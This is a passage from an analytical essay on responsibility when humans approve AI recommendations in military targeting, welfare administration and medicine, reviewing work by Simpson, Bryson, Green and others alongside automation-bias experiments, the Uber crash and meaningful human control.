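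One proposal is that the chatbot speaks for someone else. Philip Nickel compares it to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Williams and Bayne object that such cases normally have a clear principal, the person on whose behalf the proxy speaks. The three sentences of explanation on the officer's screen have no obvious principal. The developer never saw them, and the officer's army has not said it stands behind them. Nickel acknowledges that "nobody at all" may be responsible for artificial speech.

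*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) explains why a model's text is so easy to mistake for testimony. A model trained on human writing inherits traces of people's testimony, but no speaker takes responsibility for the new sentences. People may still learn from them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that a model's "quasi-assertions" could pass on knowledge much as assertions do, and discusses an airport announcement that might come from an employee or a computer. A traveller can learn the gate number from either. If the number is wrong, the traveller can complain to the airport in both cases, so the source of the knowledge need not be the party responsible for it.

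This suggests that an organisation could supply the missing speaker by formally adopting the model's text as its own. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) accepts that such outputs can justify something only if someone takes responsibility for them, but points out that taking responsibility does not provide the grounds. The caseworker's signature on a draft letter gives the tenant someone to complain to, but it doesn't show that the payroll record belongs to the tenant.

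### AlphaGo's move 37

The philosopher Thomas Simpson denies that approving a recommendation always makes a commander responsible for it. His main example in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game shocked expert commentators, and AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Later commentators suggested that this move won the game.

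Simpson calls this property "unpredictable brilliance". He traces it partly to practice, since AlphaGo had played itself repeatedly and kept whatever worked, including moves humans had dismissed as unwise. The program also maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. Similarly, an AI pilot that won a series of simulated dogfights 5–0 favoured head-on shots, which human pilots avoid because they are extremely dangerous.

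Simpson expects military software to recommend surprising plans too, and thinks these may bring the largest advantages. Suppose it proposes sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry. The plan contradicts accepted military practice, so the commander has no accepted standard for judging it. Simpson argues that she can go only on how reliable the software's recommendations are in general, and establishing that is mainly the job of the people who test, buy and authorise the software. If she uses it as they direct and the plan fails, she is not to blame, and responsibility has moved to the people and institutions that authorised the system and regulate its use.

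Speed can have the same effect. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, can fire with an operator's approval. Simpson imagines a successor that must hit 1,000 targets in five seconds while the operator holds down a button. She is in the loop, because the system stops if she lets go. But she has five milliseconds per target, so Simpson finds it highly doubtful that she is responsible for any particular mistake. He adds that this arrangement could suit the armed forces, which could avoid responsibility by holding her liable, and that it would exploit her.

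Simpson then extends the conclusion to unsurprising recommendations. Once an institution has authorised the software, its commanders deserve neither blame nor praise for following its recommendations. The institution may not deserve blame either. Simpson thinks someone is always responsible, but not always blameworthy. If the authorisers kept the risk to civilians as low as technology allows, and lower than an army without the system would have imposed, a mistaken killing may be a tragedy for which nobody deserves blame.

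### Objections to Simpson

Simpson agrees that commanders can refuse, but says the consequences of refusing are likely to be severe. This is convincing for the ship, which might sink if the operator let go of the button, but less so for the officer's list, where leaving a building for the next shift would often do little harm. The freedom to refuse should therefore count for more when waiting is less harmful.

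A commander may also have more to go on than the software's general reliability. In Simpson's example, the tank makes sense because the software rates enemy infantry in the streets as very unlikely, and the commander could send a drone to check. Simpson anticipates this objection and replies that the software may not show her such assessments. But if it doesn't, someone chose to design or buy it that way, and they can answer for that choice.

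The extension to ordinary recommendations seems wrong. A commander who would have chosen the same plan for her own reasons can explain and defend it, and another office's approval of the software doesn't seem to make the decision any less hers.

The authorisers may know little more than she does about how the system will perform. Simpson stresses that training can't reproduce a real enemy, who adapts, so their test results may be a poor guide to the next campaign. But they choose to field the system despite this uncertainty, and they have months to think about it instead of minutes, which is a good reason to hold them responsible.

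Simpson considers an objection from several bioethicists, who worry that AI advice could weaken patients' trust in their doctors and reduce their part in decisions, even when it improves treatment. He answers that patients may accept a worse outcome to understand their treatment, but a commander may not make that trade for her soldiers. She has to achieve her objective with the least risk to them and to civilians. If the army knows that the software does this better than she does, she has a duty to follow its advice. But if the army imposes this duty, it can't then treat her freedom to refuse as proof that the decision was hers.

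### Weighing civilian harm

General reliability also requires a way to count successes, and for some questions there isn't one. The law of war's rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (Woodcock, 2023) separates software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate from software that only supplies information for that judgment, and argues that the first kind is unfit for the purpose.

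Woodcock gives several reasons. A model's output depends on how well a new case fits patterns in its training data, whereas the law requires a judgement on the circumstances of the attack. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the person who weighs them should be able to appreciate the value of a human life. The point about training data is the least persuasive, because human commanders also learn from earlier cases. The lack of a common unit is more serious. We can measure a Go program's reliability by counting its wins, but to measure how often software is right about whether civilian harm is "excessive", we would first have to decide what counts as excessive. The general reliability on which Simpson's commander depends therefore has no clear meaning here.

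Software that only informs avoids this problem, since people can later check an estimate of how many civilians were in a building. But information can also shape the judgement. Woodcock's example is software that uses patterns of behaviour to tell civilians from fighters. If it classes armed men of a certain age as fighters, fewer civilians appear in the estimate, and an attack looks more proportionate than it is. Even a procedural number can do this, as Dorsey (2025) describes in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*. From 2011 the US military set limits on expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. The limits were meant to pass difficult cases upwards, but Dorsey argues they risked becoming a standard for how many deaths were acceptable. Informing is still the better role for software in these judgements, provided someone questions how it arrived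 at its counts.

### Why call it a tool at all?

Bryson rejects the alternatives because they give people an excuse. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she objects to any legal or public-relations arrangement that lets people blame a robot. She compares it to blaming the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on a few "bad apples" among the privates, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created their working conditions. Her civilian example is an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. By automating the station, the railway has lowered the standard of service that anyone there can be held accountable for.

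Several policies follow this approach. The British research council EPSRC issued principles of robotics in 2011, which IJCAI's *Ethics panel* reproduces. They describe robots as tools and products, and humans as the responsible agents. They also require that people can find out who is legally responsible for a robot, much as a car's title identifies its owner. Bryson (2025), in *Piercing the AI veil*, counts three of the five principles as duties of developers and two as duties of owners or operators. She also repeats a warning from an article she wrote with two legal scholars, that legal personality for AI "would be the ultimate shell company". A shell company has few assets, and its owners can use it to shield themselves from claims. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, in *Of, For, and By the People*, conclude that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs whatever moral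 interests their legal status might protect.

An organisation that buys a system as a tool also needs one whose results a human can answer for. Bryson, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that a judge cannot base a ruling on a model's approximation of earlier cases that the judge doesn't know, and needs software that finds real, documented cases. Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) reasoned similarly. They were most comfortable with language models as tools whose suggestions they could review and reject, and one software engineer said, "I need to be able to stand behind the decision."

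People may not behave as the description implies. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that generative AI systems encourage users to treat them as collaborators whose "judgments" they can defer to. Bryson would change the design, avoiding human appearance where possible and making it clear that the system is a machine. That would help with a chatty assistant, but not with the officer's problem, which is a lack of time and evidence.

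Bryson and Simpson both place much of the responsibility above the person at the controls, though they seem to disagree because she insists on the operator's responsibility and he often excuses that person. Bryson's "operator" can be an organisation, whose responsibility she says is even clearer when it builds and owns the machines. The city is then the user of its benefits software, which it uses through people such as the caseworker.

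### Stopping the argument halfway

The claim "it is only a tool" can be used to hold the user responsible, which requires all four steps of the argument, or to avoid a rule about automated decisions, which requires only the first two. Those two steps do not identify a person who made the decision.

Developers can class a recommendation as tool output through the way they describe the product. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) examines a system that gives recruiters information about candidates' answers. The provider's statement of intended use describes the system as a tool that does not make the decisions. The paper finds that this wording promotes human oversight but also defers responsibility, whether or not the provider meant it to. It concludes that a company supplying the information on which others base a decision can't be fully absolved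 of responsibility for the outcome. Contracts can have a similar effect. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that terms of service for AI programming tools set out responsibilities and disclaimers between provider and user.

Keles (2025) describes what can happen after an error: the user didn't fully understand the algorithm, the designer assumed it would be used responsibly, and the AI can't be blamed. In the tenant's case, the developer says it sold a score and the city made the decisions. The city says it relied on the developer's expertise and the score merely informed a caseworker. The caseworker says he followed a recommendation his employer had told him to use. All of these statements could be true, and the tenant would still have nobody to hold responsible.

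The solution is to hold each party to what its own statement implies. If the developer says that its customers decide, it owes them what they need to decide well, including error rates and the evidence behind each match. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* suggests a more precise statement of intended use, in which the provider accepts responsibility for specific parts of the process. If the city says that the caseworker decided, it should be able to show that he had the time, records and authority to reject the draft. If it can't, the city itself decided to cut the tenant's benefit when it set the threshold and the rules for rejecting a letter.

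## Approval, deference and blame: what the experiments show

When an organisation says a human decided, it implies that someone judged the recommendation before approving it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how well people do this, usually by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong. Other experiments examine whom people hold responsible afterwards.

### Automation bias and nominal approval

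Approval can fail as a check because of automation bias, which is a failing in the person who approves, or because the approval is nominal, meaning that the arrangement gives that person no real chance to judge. A doctor with an hour to spare and the full patient record can still defer to wrong advice. The officer in the targeting cell may distrust every entry on her list but have no way to check any of them. The difference matters for blame because the doctor had evidence and didn't use it, while the officer's superiors never gave her any.

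Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. If a doctor doesn't look for an infection because the software raised no alarm, an approval step won't catch the mistake, because the software made no recommendation for anyone to approve.

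*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies approval arrangements by how far the human can change the result. It borrows from computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve, and treats the human as an outside source that the program consults. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only let the program finish or stop it. In "endpoint action", the human answers one real question after the program has done its work, and the program returns that answer as its output. In "involved interaction", the program consults the human repeatedly as it runs. A route planner uses trivial monitoring if it offers the driver one route to accept or reject, endpoint action if it offers several to choose from, and involved interaction if the driver helps to work out the route from the start.

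On this classification, the officer and the caseworker do trivial monitoring. Their power to veto can still be a serious safeguard if they have time and evidence. A choice among several options can be a choice in name only, as when a driver who has never seen the area picks one of six routes. But Chiodo and colleagues suspect that trivial monitoring is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to stop the process. They add that it can hide faults in how the organisation designed the work.

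### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only parts of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

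Respondents changed 23 per cent of their answers. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, after AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with some and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate what they know.

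A changed answer wasn't necessarily a sign of bias, though, because half of the recommendations were right and people who had done badly during practice had good reason to follow them. The curve therefore measures reliance and only suggests where people relied too much.

The experiment shows that a description alone can change how people treat advice, because the wording was otherwise identical. People changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. They followed the human more than the AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed the AI more when it was described as still in testing.

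Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, and the public about 18 per cent. (They also give figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.)

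The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the researchers did not assign participants to training, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also much better at the task before the experiment began, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the other group. If training reduces deference, an army that trains its officers well has a better case for saying that the officers made the decisions.

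Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This comparison looks unreliable. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of either kind. Their analysis of the public contains 1,592, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

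People sometimes reject a machine's correct output, with terrible results. When the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. A crew that overrules a system has clearly made its own decision, even if that decision is a bad one.

### Doctors and language models

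Professional experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

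Language models can add reasons and sources to their suggestions, which might help doctors spot errors or make the errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment carried out in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent in the group with error-free recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers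 Clinicians Wrong*.

The researchers attribute the gap between the two groups to automation bias, but their design can't separate the effect of following bad advice from the effect of having less good advice. One group received correct recommendations for all six cases, and the other for only three. Doctors in the second group who ignored every planted error would still have had less help. A third group working without the model would have shown how much of the gap was due to deference.

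Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing the advice. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own.

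The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They did not follow the model blindly. They adopted its answer 64 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own 65 per cent of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

How they judged the citations made a large difference:

| Situation | Doctor saw no supporting citation | Doctor saw at least one |
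|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right | Adopted the right answer in 17 of 50 cases | Adopted it in 93 of 121 |
| Doctor right, model wrong | Kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases | Kept it in 8 of 23 |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Doctors who were unsure of their first answer may have been more likely both to find a citation convincing and to change their minds. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

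Even so, the failure in this study differs from rubber-stamping. The doctors read and assessed the evidence, and some of it misled them. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. This kind of approval is more than nominal, but it isn't fully independent, because the system that made the recommendation also selected the evidence for judging it. The officer is in a similar position when she reads the three sentences of explanation on her screen. A doctor misled by a plausible citation has a better excuse than one who never looked at the evidence, and more of the blame falls on the people who designed the display.

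Language models can still improve doctors' performance on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In a later trial, doctors using it scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and in a 2026 trial AI help improved diagnosis. Yet doctors working with a model did not reliably outperform the model working alone. If a hospital requires a doctor's approval because it expects her to catch the model's errors, these results give little support for that expectation. If it instead wants the patient to have someone who can explain the treatment, it has to make sure the doctor can explain it.

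### Policies that rely on human approval

Many governments have assumed that having a person approve an algorithm's output is an effective safeguard. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that any of these policies rely on.

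Some evidence shows people deferring to algorithms. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong. Other evidence shows people overruling algorithms with bad results. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

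These failures have different implications for responsibility. The London officers seem to have relied on the software for much of their judgement, but the judges used their own when they overruled it. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release is, if anything, more clearly responsible for the detention than one who follows a recommendation to detain. Green's evidence therefore casts more doubt on approval as a way to prevent harm than on whether anyone decided. He also acknowledges some contrary evidence from an evaluation of child-welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the software's errors.

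Green also objects that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for harm onto low-level staff. He proposes that an agency be required to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. This would put the burden of proof on the agency that chose the software and designed the job, instead of on whoever is reviewing a case when it goes wrong.

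### A thousand recommendations a day

To illustrate what such evidence might look like, suppose a benefits agency's software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 3 per cent of them are wrong. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 288 seconds per recommendation if nobody takes a break. Assume for simplicity that they never reject a correct recommendation.

| What the reviewers do | Errors caught | Errors approved | Total approved |
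|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% of errors | 24 | 6 | 976 |
| Catch 20% of errors | 6 | 24 | 994 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |

A person signed off on every error in the third column, and the agency can truthfully say this of each error in all three rows.

The agency could hardly tell from its ordinary records which reviewers catch most errors and which miss most of them, because the first group approves 97.6 per cent of recommendations and the second 99.4 per cent. Each reviewer sees only about three errors a day, so chance could hide the difference for some time. The rarity of errors may also make reviewers less careful, since someone who approves everything is right 97 times out of 100 and will rarely have a reason to stop. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation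 whose accuracy varied.

Suppose that a proper check takes ten minutes, because the reviewer has to compare dates of birth and ring the payroll company. Ten reviewers can check 480 recommendations a day. They have to approve the other 520 unread or let a backlog build up. If they approve them unread, about 16 errors pass. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of errors also miss about three of the 14 or so in the 480 they check. Some 18 or 19 errors then pass each day, even though every reviewer works hard and checks well. The agency would need 21 reviewers to check everything. By employing ten and forbidding a backlog, its managers have decided to leave more than half of the recommendations unchecked, and approval of those is nominal whoever signs.

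The agency could measure how many errors its staff catch by adding recommendations it knows are wrong, counting how many the staff reject, and withdrawing any they approve before they take effect. A catch rate of 80 per cent would support the agency's claim that its staff make the decisions. If the agency found a rate of 20 per cent and changed nothing, it could no longer claim that the errors surprised it.

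### What approvers feel responsible for

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how restricting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left all six actions available, or greyed out some as unsafe so that participants could select only four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it never greyed out the correct action. The researchers rigged the tenth so that every action led to a crash, so every participant saw at least one.

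Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than the others. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups either. The abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the results include a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

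The people with one option were in much the same position as the officer and the caseworker, who can accept or reject a proposal. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that the option to reject was a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. The officer's veto is more useful because it stops a strike, so the experiment may understate the responsibility someone in her job would feel.

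The final round was rigged so that no choice could prevent a crash, so by Jiang and Naumov's definition no participant was responsible for it. Yet when asked about responsibility straight afterwards, people who had picked from two or more actions felt more responsible than people who had been given one. If they were thinking of that crash, having a choice made them feel more responsible even though it changed nothing. An organisation could exploit this by adding options to a screen to make its staff feel that they are deciding. Faas and colleagues warn designers against pseudo-choices for a similar reason. They also found that restricting options improved accuracy only when a single action remained, so the arrangement that produced the best results also left people feeling least responsible for them.

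Feeling less responsible doesn't excuse anyone. A caseworker who has the time and records to check a letter is still at fault for not checking it, even if the single button makes him feel like a spectator. But his employer chose the button and should expect it to make him feel that way.

### Whom other people blame

How much outsiders blame an approver may not match how responsible the approver feels. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence Brings Responsibility*, asked people about drivers who used a warning system. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system when AI powered it, but not when it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both systems as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when an accident was avoided than blame when one happened.

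This suggests that calling an AI system a tool may not be enough to keep people from blaming it, since these participants already thought of it as one. But the experiment changed the technology as well as the label. A cleaner test would be to describe the same software as a tool to half of the participants and as an agent to the other half, then ask how much they blame the person who used it. That would show whether an organisation can shift blame onto its staff just by calling the software a tool.

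Two studies tested how AI advice affects mock jurors' judgments of doctors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who was sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the problem than if it had also missed it.

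Both results give a cautious doctor a reason to agree with the machine. If she follows wrong advice, the machine's error partly shields her from blame, but if she overrules correct advice, there is a record that she was warned. How courts would rule is a separate question. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described the same pressure to agree. The lab experiments on deference left this incentive out, so deference may be more common in hospitals than in the experiments.

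Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, thinks that some workers are blamed whatever they do. A social worker who overrides an algorithm before a tragedy is blamed for ignoring the data, but following it brings blame for enforcing its bias. The medical studies suggest that overriding can be riskier for the professional than following, even when it is better for the patient.

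### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system can stay in use because a person has already taken the blame for its failure.

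A frequently cited example is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television show, according to Htin. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

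Htin calls the driver a "liability sponge". On this account, her distraction was a predictable effect of the job. People who passively monitor a system that nearly always works become worse at noticing when it fails, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A company that relies on someone to watch such a system for hours should expect their attention to lapse.

The case fits Elish's term less well than this suggests, because the driver had a steering wheel and a brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising its drivers poorly. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

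A person can be partly to blame and still serve as a crumple zone. The driver was at fault for looking away, but the company had made that more likely, and only she faced a criminal charge. The officer in the targeting cell is a clearer example because she could have watched her screen for the full three minutes without learning who was in the building, whereas the driver could have seen the woman on the road if she had looked up.

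### From experiments to courts and armies

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases with a fixed set of facts. Researchers can change one fact at random and see whether people's answers change, which is a good way to test whether that fact matters to them. However, mock jurors read an undisputed account and answer alone within minutes, whereas real jurors hear rival experts, receive instructions on the law and argue with one another. In many countries a judge decides the case without a jury, and lawyers settle many claims before trial. Vignettes may still help to predict settlements, since lawyers consider what ordinary people would think when they bargain, but they can't be used to estimate how often a doctor who overruled an AI system would lose in court.

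Laboratory conditions are especially unlike war. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents faced no enemy, and their mistakes killed no one. Officers might take more care because lives are at stake, or less because they are exhausted and under pressure from a commander to finish. Kahn and colleagues also note that even unbiased officers can over-rely on software if their army instructs them to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest experiments with teams, since surveys of individuals cannot test this.

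The error rates differ too. Half of the recommendations were wrong in both the aircraft experiment and the flawed-advice group of the ChatGPT trial. If people defer more to systems that rarely fail, these experiments may understate deference to good software. Medical trials are often unrealistic too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of language-model support for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations.

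An army therefore can't assume that a catch rate from a survey holds in a targeting cell. It could measure its own rate by planting false entries during an exercise in which officers have the same queue, software and three minutes per entry as they would in war.

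## Meaningful human control and why decision support falls outside it

Suppose an army runs that exercise and its officers catch one planted error in five. Whether the army can still say that its officers decide depends on how much control a decision requires. Governments and campaigners usually discuss this question in terms of "meaningful human control", which means enough human control over a system to make humans answerable for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and many of the rules that grew out of that debate do not cover software that only makes recommendations.

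### From a slogan to two conditions

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) traces it to three worries. The weapons may not be able to tell civilians from fighters, some people think it wrong to let any machine decide who dies, and there may be nobody to hold responsible afterwards. The principle addresses all three by keeping humans in control of decisions about lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. Denmark and other governments adopted the wording, but neither officials nor engineers had a detailed account of what it required, which probably made it easier to agree on.

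*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of meaningful human control as avoiding responsibility gaps. Having a human in the loop isn't enough to avoid them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of an operator "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Operators may also influence one part of a process but not the more important parts, or may not know what the machine can do. A regulation that simply named such a person as responsible would be unfair and hard to enforce, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

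Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their own account on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps him from going into the street to help a person in danger sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine, its interface and its operators as one process, and adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to the whole.

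They call the first condition tracking, which requires the process to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. They borrow the test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A targeting system should indicate that children are at a target if they are there, and should not if they aren't. A run of correct answers doesn't prove that a system passes. In one of their examples, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Targeting software could pass its acceptance tests in the same way, by detecting aerials and parked vans rather than the targets themselves.

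The relevant reasons also include non-legal ones. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser says whether the armed forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser says whether they should. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lose a local community's cooperation. Software that ranks buildings by military value won't respond to reasons like these, so a person in the process has to.

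The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly blame him or her for those effects. Being in a position to understand these things is enough. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver has lost control by the time of the crash but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With machines, responsibility may trace back to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they did their work badly, they may be responsible for an accident.

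### In the loop without control

The officer who approved the strike on the family's home was in the loop, but the process did not track the most important fact, that the command post had left nine days earlier. The entry was still in her queue with a score of 0.87. If the command post had still been there, she would have seen the same screen and clicked the same button. One false entry doesn't prove that tracking fails, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability, not perfection. But software that never lowers a score as its evidence gets older will fail for every building whose occupants have moved out, and she could not make up for that in three minutes.

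Tracing can fail at the same time. Suppose the people involved are in these positions:

| Person | Understands the software's limits? | Expects to answer for the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | No, her training did not mention old evidence | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No, he assumes that officers check the date |
| General | No, his test report covers an earlier version | Yes |

Nobody in the table meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap in nearly the same case, where programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

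The result depends on what the general knows. If he had an accurate report but didn't read it, he was in a position to understand, so he could satisfy tracing. If he read it, learned that one entry in eight was false and accepted this for speed, he would satisfy tracing and perhaps make the process satisfy tracking too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. The weapon is under her control because it serves her reasons, even though they are bad, and she is culpable for the attack. Meaningful human control therefore ensures that someone can answer for a strike, even a wrongful one. Identical software can pass or fail depending on what a general knows, which makes sense for a rule about blame but is awkward for a design standard.

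### What the official texts cover

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other armed forces use different wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, there are three official formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law.

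The sentence is about design, even though "judgment" sounds more demanding than "control". A weapon can allow its operator to exercise judgment even when her unit's schedule leaves no time for it. Other parts of the directive come closer to tracking and tracing by requiring realistic testing, training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. These rules would have helped the officer if they had applied to her software.

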